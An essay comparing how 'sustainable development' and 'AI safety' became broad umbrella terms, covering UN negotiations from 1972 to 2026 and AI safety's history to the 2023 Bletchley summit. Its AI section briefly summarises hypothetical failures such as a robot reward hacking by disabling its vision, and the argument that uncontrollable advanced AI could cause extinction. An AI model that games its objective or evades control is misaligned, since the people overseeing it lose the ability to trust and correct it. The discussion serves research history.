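# Umbrella ideals that absorb conflicting goals: sustainable development and AI safety compared

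## What an umbrella ideal is and what it is for

An umbrella ideal is a goal that almost everyone endorses under one name, but that is defined loosely enough to include different and sometimes conflicting aims. "Justice" and "the public interest" are old examples. This breadth is useful in politics because people who would disagree over a detailed plan can still endorse the ideal, although doing so commits them to very little.

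Sustainable development is the best-known modern umbrella ideal. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations body, described it as development that meets people's present needs and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) describe the term as an effort to combine concern for the global environment with hopes for economic growth, and so end a standoff between environmental movements and industry, and between rich and poor countries.

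In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, a concern that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its broad sense, it means preventing or reducing any harm from AI, including biased decisions and loss of privacy. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the broad sense and reports that researchers do not agree on what belongs to the field. Responsible AI is an even looser term, which companies, governments and armed forces use for developing and using AI under principles they have stated.

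A term can be broad without being defective. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a *concept*, which is general and easy to agree on, from the rival *conceptions* that fill it in. Everyone supports justice, but people hold different conceptions of it because they disagree about fairness, equality and desert. Similarly, a critic can reject one conception of AI safety, such as one based on a particular view of advanced AI's place in human history, and still accept the concept. This distinction fits some disagreements under a shared name but fits others badly, because people use "the term is too broad" to complain about three different things.

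### Vagueness, ambiguity and conflict

A word is vague when its limits are unclear. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, or whether a man of 180 cm is tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that some words are vague in more than one dimension. For example, "intelligent" leaves open which abilities matter, how to weigh them, and how much of them a person needs. "Sustainable" and "safe" are also vague in more than one dimension.

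A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, and vague when its meaning has no exact boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "child" to show the difference. The word is ambiguous because it can mean someone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can specify which within ordinary usage. It is also vague because ordinary usage doesn't settle the exact day on which a young person stops being a child. In AI policy, the phrase "AI security" is ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that it may refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to what advanced AI means for national security. A shift in meaning is harder to notice when a word's technical and everyday senses are similar. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of "agent", which companies apply to software that completes tasks, and which journalists then use in headlines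 about who is to blame when agents go wrong.

(Not everyone draws the line in the same place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings lie very near each other. The practical difference survives.)

Conflicting aims conflict however people word them. For example, a minister who promises cheaper homes to buyers and higher house prices to owners has made two clear promises that conflict.

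Vagueness, ambiguity and conflict also need different remedies. A threshold deals with vagueness, as when a regulator sets a limit for a pollutant, and an extra word deals with ambiguity. Neither resolves a conflict, which requires someone to choose, compromise or find a way to loosen the constraint behind it. A sharper definition may even harm a coalition by exposing a conflict that looser wording had hidden.

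Umbrella ideals are usually vague, ambiguous, and made up of aims that can conflict. AI safety is vague because nobody has fixed how small a harm, or how unlikely a disaster, still counts. It is ambiguous between the narrow and broad senses. Some of its aims can also conflict. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list both the private concentration of power and the enabling of terrorism among the harms that the field should address. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download may reduce the concentration of power, but it also makes the model available to would-be terrorists. Rip and Voß see the ongoing dispute over how to define sustainable development as a continuation of older struggles, between ecology and economy and between North and South, that the term's supporters had hoped to move past.

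### What people use umbrella terms for

The most obvious use of an umbrella ideal is to gather allies. The political scientists Béland and Cox call an idea a *coalition magnet* when it is open to several readings, so that it attracts groups with different interests, and when "policy entrepreneurs" use it to build a coalition. A policy entrepreneur is a person or body that promotes a particular solution. Sustainability is one of their three cases. Entrepreneurs first frame the idea in a new way. Influential figures then adopt it, which makes it respectable, and people who had been at odds, or who had never cared about the issue, come to support it.

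Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, used this account to explain why childcare and early education expanded more in Germany and South Korea than in England and Japan. German and Korean reformers presented childcare as an answer to several national problems, including low birth rates, labour supply and children's development, so employers and conservatives had their own reasons to back it. In Japan the case rested mainly on the birth rate, and in England on various existing government priorities. The enrolment figures support the argument well for Korea, where the share of under-threes in childcare rose from 38% in 2010 to 63% in 2018, and for England, where it hardly changed from 2005 to 2017. They give less support to the contrast between Germany, where the share rose from 17% in 2005 to 38% in 2018, and Japan, where it rose from 16% to 32% over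 the same period.

Childcare is also something concrete that a government can build and count, and the German coalition agreed on it for many different reasons. People who share an umbrella ideal often use the same name for different policies. That is a weaker kind of agreement, and evidence from the childcare case does not automatically apply to it.

Scientists use broad names to raise money. Rip and Voß, who study how societies govern science, reserve "umbrella term" for a name that ties a bundle of research to something society wants. Their fullest example is nanotechnology. Through the 1990s, many of the researchers involved cared little for the label and were happy to do materials science or chemistry. In 2000, President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which its backers justified with talk of a third industrial revolution. Other governments began comparing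 their spending and arguing that they must not lag behind, and institutes put the word in their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

Scientists had used the name to protect their research, but outsiders later used it to put pressure on them, because funders wanted the results they had been promised. A Dutch research consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 could present its work as basic science with some possible applications. Its successor had to frame much of its research around energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on possible risks.

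In sustainability research, "global change research", "earth system science" and "sustainability science" competed for the role that "nanotechnology" had filled alone. National and regional funders also found such research awkward to support because its benefits are global. As a result, no fixed set of research had formed under "sustainability" by 2013, so Rip and Voß decline to call it an umbrella term in their strict sense. They grant that the word was still influential enough for some researchers to relabel existing work just to qualify for grants. An umbrella ideal is a broader category, which requires wide endorsement and open content but not a research programme.

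### How broad terms widen and decline

People use coalition magnets on purpose, but terms can also widen without anyone planning it. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) gave that name to the gradual spread of psychology's concepts of harm. The spread is *horizontal* when a word comes to cover new kinds of case and *vertical* when it comes to cover milder ones. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, illustrate both with bullying. In the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. It then spread horizontally to adults at work, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened once or had a target of equal or higher standing. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has crept in both directions in AI.

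Haslam thinks the effects are mixed. Counting neglect as child abuse gives neglected children a better claim to help, but using the same word for mild and grave cases may lead people to take the grave ones less seriously.

There is decent evidence that creep occurs, with one exception. A study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018 found that several harm-related words had become more frequent and that some had broadened. But a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual, from 1980 to 2013, found no general loosening, although certain diagnoses, including autism, did expand. Haslam and colleagues describe this result as surprising. It hints that concepts with written criteria are less prone to creep than words in general use.

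*Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police* (Hirsch and Levin, 1999) is the best-known account of what happens to an overstretched term, though it deals with academic terms. It defines an umbrella construct as a broad concept that scholars use to cover and account for a diverse set of phenomena. Its example is "organizational effectiveness", once at the forefront of organisation theory. A profitable firm, a hospital that saves more patients and a union that keeps its members could all count as effective, which made the term both appealing and problematic.

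In their model, the construct begins in excitement, as researchers see connections between scattered pieces of work. Then colleagues with a narrower outlook, the "validity police", challenge it by asking whether studies that use the same word measure the same thing. Researchers respond by sorting the construct into types. After that, scholars either make the construct coherent, dispute it permanently, or give it up, in which case it collapses.

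Effectiveness collapsed as a construct. Scholars studied it less and less, while research on its components continued to thrive. Hirsch and Levin also noticed that work on organizational "performance", a nearly identical construct, seemed to have replaced it. Scholars may therefore have dropped the term while still wanting the idea.

From this one case they drew some general propositions:

- Umbrella constructs arise most often in fields whose members share no agreed theory.
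- Every umbrella construct will sooner or later face a serious challenge to its validity.
- The challenge need not be fatal, because coherence and permanent dispute are possible outcomes as well as collapse.
- The elements outlive the umbrella.
- A construct is easier to bring down when practitioners, the people outside universities who might use it, do not support it.

The point about practitioners matters most when the model is applied outside academia. Sustainable development and AI safety both have government offices, budgets and company departments behind them, so by Hirsch and Levin's reasoning they should withstand criticism that would end a purely academic term. But survival is poor evidence that a term is useful, since officials can keep using it long after it has stopped guiding anyone's decisions.

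### Four tests of usefulness

A better measure has to be based on what people do with the term. The four tests below were made for this comparison, and none of the authors above proposed them as a set.

1. Does the term gather a coalition? Endorsement is cheap, so the test is whether people with different interests act together under the name. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, in *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, compare two slogans of the European Commission. "Europe of Knowledge" won member states over to closer cooperation in education. "Solidarity" drew attention to asylum seekers at the southern border but produced no lasting agreement on how to distribute them, because governments distrusted what the Commission meant by the word.

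2. Does it rule anything out? If every project qualifies, the term cannot help anyone choose between projects. Nanotechnology passed this test, somewhat brutally. Eric Drexler had promoted the word since the 1980s for a programme of "molecular manufacturing", and once the large budgets arrived, mainstream researchers dismissed the programme as science fiction and shut it out of the field.

3. Does it change law, money or organisations? The American initiative of 2000 counts, because it brought government agencies that seldom cooperated into a joint funding effort. An institute that changes its name and nothing else does not.

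4. Does it let failure be seen? In the 1990s governments and cities invested in projects under the banner of the "information superhighway". When projects failed, officials blamed circumstances and paid for more of them, according to research by Kornelia Konrad that Rip and Voß cite. Britain's research councils took more of a risk when they repeated an estimate that products using nanotechnology would contribute a trillion dollars to the world economy by 2015. A claim with a figure and a date can turn out wrong in public.

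A term will rarely do well on all four, because they conflict. Open content makes it easier to gather a coalition, but each exclusion or deadline added later gives some member a reason to leave.

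## How sustainable development came to cover incompatible agendas

Sustainable development became a broad concept through a series of negotiations between 1972 and 2015. At most of them, negotiators settled a dispute by writing both sides' aims into the text without deciding which should take priority.

"Sustainable" originally had a fairly exact meaning. For decades, foresters and fishery managers used it to describe harvesting trees or fish without depleting the stock, as Tortajada (2005) recounts in *Sustainable Development*. Anyone with the right figures could check whether a fishery met that standard. In 1975, a small group of environmental scientists meeting in Nairobi under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) extended the idea to economic development as a whole, where the standard is much harder to state. Governments had already struck the first of the bargains by then.

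### Stockholm, 1972

In 1968, Sweden proposed a United Nations conference on the environment, which met in Stockholm four years later. *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment* (Sohn, 1973) traces the conference's main text through its drafts. Sohn, a Harvard law professor, attended the conference as an observer.

A working group of governments produced the first draft in 1971, with 17 principles, and its members disagreed about practically every paragraph. Critics' two main complaints were that the draft separated the environment from development, which would make it a tool for "purely restrictive, anti-developmental" policies, and that it failed to put each state's sovereignty over its own environment first. A second draft, with 23 principles, met enough of these objections for the preparatory committee to speak of a "delicate balance" and send it to the Stockholm conference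 without approving or rejecting it. The conference reopened the text at China's request. Many amendments followed, and the negotiators finished only on the last day, after an all-night session.

The final text does not define "human environment", though some members of the committee had wanted it to. Others replied that governments might not agree on a definition and that trying to write one could delay everything else.

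The declaration that the United Nations (1972) adopted has 26 principles, and each party could find its own among them:

- Conservationists got Principles 2 to 7, on protecting wildlife, ecosystems and the seas. Under Principle 6, states must halt the discharge of toxic substances in quantities that the environment cannot render harmless.
- Developing countries got Principles 8 to 12. These call development "essential", ask for transfers of money and technology and for stable commodity prices, and state that no country's environmental policies should harm the development of poorer ones. Principle 23 adds that standards suited to the most advanced countries may be wrong for the rest.
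- All governments got the right, in Principle 21, to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. The same sentence makes them responsible for not damaging the environment of other states.

The preamble attributes most environmental problems in developing countries to under-development, and those in industrialised countries generally to industry and technology. Both claims may well be true, but together they mean that solving the problems of developing countries requires more of the industry and technology that cause problems in industrialised ones.

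The negotiators knew that the two aims could conflict. In Principle 14 they called rational planning an essential tool for "reconciling any conflict" between development and the environment, but they gave no rule for cases where planning fails to do so. The declaration does not yet use the phrase "sustainable development" for the two aims together.

### The World Conservation Strategy, 1980

Conservationists supplied the name "sustainable development". The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and private conservation groups, prepared a global plan with money from UNEP and the World Wildlife Fund. IUCN's director-general, Lee Talbot, described its preparation in a 1980 lecture. IUCN sent each of the four official drafts to its whole membership and to nearly a thousand scientists and advisers. Talbot says in *The World's Conservation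 Strategy* that the first was "essentially a wildlife conservation textbook", because many conservationists still saw development as the enemy.

He said frankly that conservationists had lost political, financial and moral support through their earlier approach. They usually heard of a project only after engineers had finished their studies and governments had signed the contracts, so all they could do was try to stop it. This made them look hostile to development, or even to human welfare. They wanted to be involved at the planning stage, and in return they could tell developers that good projects depended on conservation. A dam soon fills with silt if nobody protects the land upstream, and a livestock scheme with no limit on the number of animals ends in overgrazing.

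The conservationists kept most of the content in this bargain. IUCN's *World Conservation Strategy* (1980) has three objectives, all about living nature: to maintain essential ecological processes, to preserve genetic diversity, and to ensure that people use species and ecosystems sustainably. Advocates of development got a mention in the subtitle, *Living Resource Conservation for Sustainable Development*, and an assurance that conservation includes using nature as well as preserving it.

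Talbot defined conservation as guiding human use of the biosphere so that it gives the greatest sustainable benefit to people now while keeping its potential "to meet the needs and aspirations of future generations". Seven years later, a United Nations commission used almost the same formula to define development.

The sponsors launched the strategy on one day in March 1980, with press conferences in 35 capitals, including Beijing, Moscow and Washington. Talbot, who ran the organisation that wrote it, thought its existence proved that conservation and development depend on each other and that the two sides could work together. This is weaker proof than he suggests, because both sides can approve a plan before either has to give up a dam or a forest.

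### The Brundtland report, 1987

In 1983 the United Nations set up the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had been both environment minister and prime minister of Norway. In her foreword to the commission's report, *Our Common Future*, she recalls that some people had wanted it to deal only with "environmental issues", which she thought would have been a grave mistake. In some political circles "environment" had come to sound naive, and many people took "development" to mean only what poor nations should do to become richer. She wanted to treat the two as one subject and to have a clear majority of commissioners from developing countries. The commissioners' report was unanimous, although she admits that each of them would have chosen different words if writing alone.

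People usually quote only the first sentence of the commission's definition, about present needs and future generations. The commission immediately added that sustainable development contains two key concepts, both of which change the meaning of that sentence.

The first concept is "needs", above all the basic needs of poor people, which the commission wanted to give "overriding priority". Taken literally, this means a country would be getting its priorities wrong if it raised middle-class incomes but did nothing for its hungry people, even if its factories were clean. But the commission soon loosened the idea by writing that sustainable development also requires giving everyone the opportunity to satisfy "their aspirations for a better life". Aspirations can grow without end, unlike a fairly definite list of needs such as food, clothing, shelter and jobs. The commission saw the difficulty,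 since it added that culture and society shape what people think they need, and that people should learn to want what the planet can support.

The second concept is limits. The commission attributed these to "the state of technology and social organization", which restricts how far the environment can meet people's needs. On this view, better technology or institutions can push the limits back, so the overview calls them "not absolute limits". The second chapter goes further and states that there is no fixed level of population or resource use beyond which disaster lies, but it says a few sentences later that "ultimate limits there are". The passages are consistent if the final limits are real but distant and people can do a good deal to put them off. Since the commission didn't estimate how distant they are, a finance minister and an ecologist can each fairly quote the same page. STEPS Centre's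 *The World Conservation Strategy* contrasts the 1980 document, which puts more weight on limits, with the 1987 report, which puts more on satisfying needs.

### The call for growth

The commission also called for faster economic growth. It thought poor countries as a whole could do little to reduce absolute poverty unless income per head grew by at least 3% a year. Because their populations were growing, total national income would have to rise by about 5% a year in the developing economies of Asia, 5.5% in Latin America, and 6% in Africa and West Asia.

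The 3% comes from the commission's hypothetical example of a country where half the people live below the poverty line, the richest fifth of households receive 50% of all income, and the poorest fifth receive 7%. If those shares stay the same, income per head has to double before the poverty rate falls to 10%, which takes about 24 years at 3% annual growth and about 70 years at 1%. If the government takes a quarter of the richest fifth's additional income and shares it among everyone else, the poverty rate reaches 10% in 18 years at 3% growth and 51 years at 1%. For poor countries, the call for growth follows quite directly from the priority given to needs.

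The argument for growth in rich countries is less direct. The commission expected them to grow by 3 to 4% a year, the minimum that international financial institutions considered necessary for these countries to help expand the world economy and so provide markets for poorer ones. It said that such growth could be environmentally sustainable if rich countries kept shifting towards activities that use less energy and material. The shift would have to be large. At 3.5% a year, an economy grows to about 5.6 times its original size in fifty years, so to keep its total use of materials level, it would have to cut the amount used per unit of output by more than 80%.

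(The overview also contains the figure of a five- to tenfold increase in the world economy over the next half-century. This was a projection of what could happen, which the commission linked to profound effects on the biosphere, and it was not a target.)

The commission acknowledged the conflicts. It wrote that agreement would be easier if every problem had a solution that left everyone better off, and that "this is seldom the case". It warned of painful choices and accepted that interpretations of sustainable development would vary, but it could only appeal to political will to make those choices. Poor countries got support for growth and a claim to priority, rich countries got support for growth on a condition that they would judge for themselves, and environmentalists got recognition of a duty to future generations.

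The General Assembly welcomed sustainable development that same year as an "overall aspirational goal for the world community". In the same resolution it noted that "different views exist on some aspects" between the commission's report and a parallel one from UNEP. According to Tortajada, United Nations agencies, development banks and nearly all governments then took up the term. Her complaint that the commission was totally silent about how to put the idea into practice is too harsh, because the commission set growth rates and devoted a chapter to legal and institutional reform. It is fairer if she means that the definition gives little help to an official deciding about a particular dam or forest.

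### Weak and strong sustainability

Such an official would first have to know what a country must pass on to future generations. Economists have given two answers, and both fit the commission's definition.

*Weak sustainability* requires a country to keep its total wealth from falling. It may use up nature as long as it builds something of equal or greater value. *Strong sustainability* requires it to keep some natural stocks no matter what it builds, because nothing people make can replace what those stocks provide. Robert Solow is the economist most closely associated with the weak version, and Herman Daly with the strong one.

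Suppose a country has natural wealth worth 100 and built wealth worth 100. It cuts down forest worth 30 and uses the proceeds to build factories worth 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wealth | 100 | 70 |
| Built wealth | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 200 | 210 |

Total wealth has risen from 200 to 210, so the country has met the weak standard. Its natural wealth has fallen from 100 to 70, so it has failed the strong standard, which requires keeping that stock whole. Two ministers could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the country is developing sustainably.

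The disagreement is about how far human-made capital can substitute for nature. Factories can replace a forest's timber by earning the money to import it, but they cannot hold soil on a hillside or bring back a species that lived only there. Importing also works only for individual countries, because the world as a whole has nowhere else to buy timber. Defenders of the weak standard can reply that a rule against any loss of nature would stop a poor country from building farms, roads and hospitals, and that today's rich countries got rich without following such a rule. Most defenders of the strong standard accept part of this reply and want to protect only the natural stocks that people cannot replace, but they then have to say which ones those are.

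The weak standard is also flawed because it depends on prices. If the accountants valued the felled forest at 30 for its timber, but its true value was 45 because it also prevented floods, then the country started with natural wealth of 115 and total wealth of 215. It still ends with 210, so it has become poorer and fails even the weak test. The World Commission on Environment and Development described this kind of error in 1987, pointing out that standard accounts of forestry income subtract the cost of cutting the trees but not the cost of regrowing them, unless someone actually spends the money.

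The commission drew on both standards. Some passages are closer to the weak one. The commission wrote that not every ecosystem can stay intact, and that a country may use up its oil and minerals if it makes sure that acceptable substitutes are available before they run out. Other passages are closer to the strong one. Development must not endanger the atmosphere, waters, soils and living beings that support life, and it must conserve species, because extinct species do not come back. The commission even suggested that abandoning a hydroelectric project to protect a rare ecosystem could count as progress. It is sensible to allow substitution for some things and forbid it for others, but the commission never specified which things belong in each group, so supporters of almost any project can claim that it is permitted.

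### Rio de Janeiro, 1992, and the three pillars

The commission had recommended an international conference, and governments held it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Many people had hoped for an "Earth Charter", a solemn statement of legal rights and duties. Governments settled for the Rio Declaration, a compromise containing 27 principles.

The bargain resembled Stockholm's, but developing countries did better this time. Principle 3 recognises a right to development. Principle 2 repeats Stockholm's rule that states may exploit their resources under their own environmental policies, but expands "environmental" to "environmental and developmental". Principle 7 gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", so that richer countries carry more of the burden. Environmentalists got the precautionary approach, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay, and the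 idea that polluters should pay. Supporters of free trade got a call for an open world economy that would bring growth "in all countries", including rich ones. The United States joined the consensus but stated for the record that it still opposed a "right to development".

Governments also opened treaties on climate change and biological diversity for signature at Rio. The climate treaty says its parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". A government could cite this sentence to defend a new coal plant as part of its right to develop, or to oppose one as unsustainable.

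Over the next decade, officials came to describe sustainable development as having three parts. At a summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments declared that economic development, social development and environmental protection were its "interdependent and mutually reinforcing pillars". The Stockholm argument had been mainly between two sides, but the social pillar let people working on health, schooling, employment or women's rights say that sustainable development was their subject too. Finance and trade ministries already had the economic pillar. As one of three equal pillars, the environment also became something to balance against growth, whereas on the strong view economies have to work within limits set by nature.

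Balancing requires a common scale, and Tortajada points out that there is none. Economists measure growth in money, social equity has its own indicators, and scientists measure the environment in physical and biological units, with no formula to convert between them. If a new port raises incomes, displaces a village and destroys a reef, the three pillars give an official no guidance beyond considering all three effects. Putting a price on the reef would provide a common scale, but it would largely mean accepting weak sustainability.

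### The Sustainable Development Goals, 2015

In 2012 governments returned to Rio and agreed to write a set of goals for every country. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted the resulting Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in 2015. The SDGs followed the eight Millennium Development Goals, which had dealt mainly with poverty, health and schooling in poor countries. The 17 SDGs have 169 targets, most of them due by 2030.

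The 17 Sustainable Development Goals included priorities from nearly every group. The list begins with poverty and hunger, as developing countries wanted. Goal 8 is about economic growth, with a target of at least 7% a year for the least developed countries, which is faster than any rate the Brundtland commission had called for. Environmentalists got separate goals on climate, oceans and life on land, and others got goals on gender equality, inequality, cities, peace and justice. Some targets are worded less firmly than others. Goal 8 also includes a target to "endeavour to decouple economic growth from environmental degradation", but it gives no figure.

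Governments described the goals as "integrated and indivisible", so no goal officially outranks another. They also agreed that each country would set its own targets, taking its circumstances into account.

Still, the SDGs were more specific than earlier texts, which had few numbers that anyone could check. They had deadlines and soon acquired more than 200 statistical indicators. No members left the coalition in 2015, even though deadlines ought to drive some out. This is probably because the deadlines applied to the world as a whole, so no particular government would have to answer for missing one.

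### Where the term stands now

Most of the deadlines are less than five years away. In July 2026 the United Nations assessed the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend (*The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*).

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track or already met | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

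As many targets are going backwards as are on course, and another 30 have too little data to judge. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network that promotes the goals, published a separate report with a similar figure, projecting that the world will achieve 16% of the targets by 2030, according to Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

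The averages hide some large gains. Since 2015, nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water and 1.2 billion have gained safely managed sanitation, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). The share of people using the internet has risen from 40% to 74%. But food insecurity is well above its 2015 level, and none of the gender equality targets is on track. Some of the gains would surely have happened without the SDGs, so the figures don't show how much the goals contributed. Official development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. In his foreword to the main report, Secretary-General António Guterres writes that the vision behind the goals "remains within reach", which is hard to reconcile with the table.

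The political consensus has also broken, though so far mostly in the United States. On 4 March 2025 the American representative Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the SDGs and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course, as Besheer (2025) reported in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*. President Obama had committed the country to them ten years earlier. The AP article *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals* described the 2025 rejection as one of the first by any country, if not the first.

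The United States voted against a resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which mentioned the SDGs in passing, objecting that it advanced "soft global governance" at the expense of US sovereignty. The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with Argentina and Israel also opposed and two countries abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting*. Critics of the first Stockholm draft had also complained about sovereignty, and negotiators satisfied them in 1972 with Principle 21. The SDGs also leave national targets to each government, but this did not satisfy the United States.

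Later in 2025, in an *Explanation of vote* to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States rejected "all references to SDGs". It listed 16 draft resolutions whose wording on the SDGs, gender or a recent United Nations pact it could not accept. References to the SDGs in disarmament texts give some idea of how far the term had spread.

Elsewhere, nearly every government still formally supports the goals. Lafortune and Sachs, who help run the Solutions Network, report that 190 of the 193 member states have presented a voluntary review of their work on the goals. The United States has never presented one, even in the years when it endorsed the goals. These reviews are weak evidence of commitment, because each government writes its own and faces no penalty for a poor one. The 162 votes are also weak evidence, because governments gave up nothing by casting them. Governments have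 now begun to discuss what should replace the goals after 2030.

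## How "AI safety" and "responsible AI" widened up to 2024

"AI safety" widened with much less negotiation than "sustainable development", which diplomats widened clause by clause in texts that governments had to approve. Researchers, companies and officials applied "AI safety" to whatever already worried them, so it meant several things by the time governments negotiated a joint text in 2023.

### The small circle

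The people who first worried about advanced AI used other names for their subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about "friendly AI", a hypothetical, highly intelligent system that would reliably act on human values. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced "AI safety engineering" in 2011. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wider public. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the field's first formal work to the 2000s, when researchers began using decision theory to reason about advanced AI.

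Their central argument is that the objective people give an AI system rarely captures everything they want. A system that pursues it single-mindedly may therefore do things people would hate. If the system is also much more capable than people are, they may not be able to stop it, and the result could be human extinction.

"AI safety" became the usual name for work on this problem. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a small group used the phrase informally for most of the decade before 2024 to refer to catastrophes that were still largely theoretical. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought they worked in entirely separate fields. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, one researcher recalls writing in a 2021 thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk.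 Outsiders had a similar view. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a young field, formed to confront the prospect of extinction, that had no conference of its own.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was the most influential early attempt to make AI safety respectable among ordinary AI researchers, and it changed what the subject covered. The paper was about "accidents", in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. It illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

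| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the design went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective leaves out the vase |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | The objective rewards seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone | Asking people about every object costs too much |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
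| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | Its training did not cover factories |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but treated these as different problems. It also said that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. In Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), Amodei later placed the work in a "middle space" between scattered technical papers on particular failures and the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which he found thought-provoking but too far from the systems that people were then building.

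This middle position suited several audiences. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". On the same day, Krakovna (2016) welcomed the paper in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. That post appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk.

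The paper's definition of an accident was also broader than its choice of topics. It set no minimum level of harm, so it covered everything from a broken vase to the ruin of a civilisation. It also included some cases of bias. Among the failures that had drawn him to safety, Amodei mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. That result was harmful and unintended, so it met the paper's definition of an accident, even though fairness was supposed to be a separate subject. The division between safety and fairness depended more on who was working on each than on what "accident" meant.

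In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched each of three of the original paper's five problems to a real deployment and looked for difficulties that the original framework had missed. By then, critics from outside the circle were using AI safety's founding text to argue about safety.

Some members of the circle had already found "safety" too wide for what they meant. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used "existential safety" to mean preventing human extinction. They noted that people did not often count fairness, accountability and transparency as AI safety problems, because most such failures pose no direct physical danger. Critch also wrote, in *Some AI research areas*, that AI safety generally means getting AI systems to avoid risks, with existential safety as an extreme special case. So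 for at least these two researchers in 2020, "safety" covered more than preventing extinction but less than ethics.

More specialised names followed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. In March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post that used the blunter name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which would be hard to extend to other goals.

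### The Bletchley summit, 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI a concern for governments, and several groups wanted a say in what "safety" would mean. The White House had arguably already used the word broadly in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* interprets the first principle, "safe and effective systems", as addressing harms such as discrimination and bias, although the *Blueprint* also has a separate principle on discrimination. When Britain announced a summit on AI safety, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, asked ministers for an "expansive" definition that would include accidents, misuse, damage to institutions such as democracy, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain.

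Lazar and Nelson similarly argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (*Science*, July 2023) that the prevailing technical agenda could not deal with the social causes of harm. They also noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products.

At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its third paragraph lists about a dozen matters that need to be addressed. They include safety, privacy, fairness, ethics and human rights, as well as regulation, accountability, human oversight of AI, less biased systems, and systems whose workings people can see and understand.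 The governments added that "all of these issues are critically important" and did not rank them, just as the SDGs officially have no order of priority.

John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the declaration had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the SDGs, "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped that governments had in effect admitted that the focus on existential risk was too restrictive, but he also wondered whether they had simply wanted a politically neutral idea that different factions could gather under.

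The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* makes the same point about neutrality and says the list is badly organised. Privacy is usually considered a human right, ethics surely includes fairness, and human oversight is a process, while most of the other items are values.

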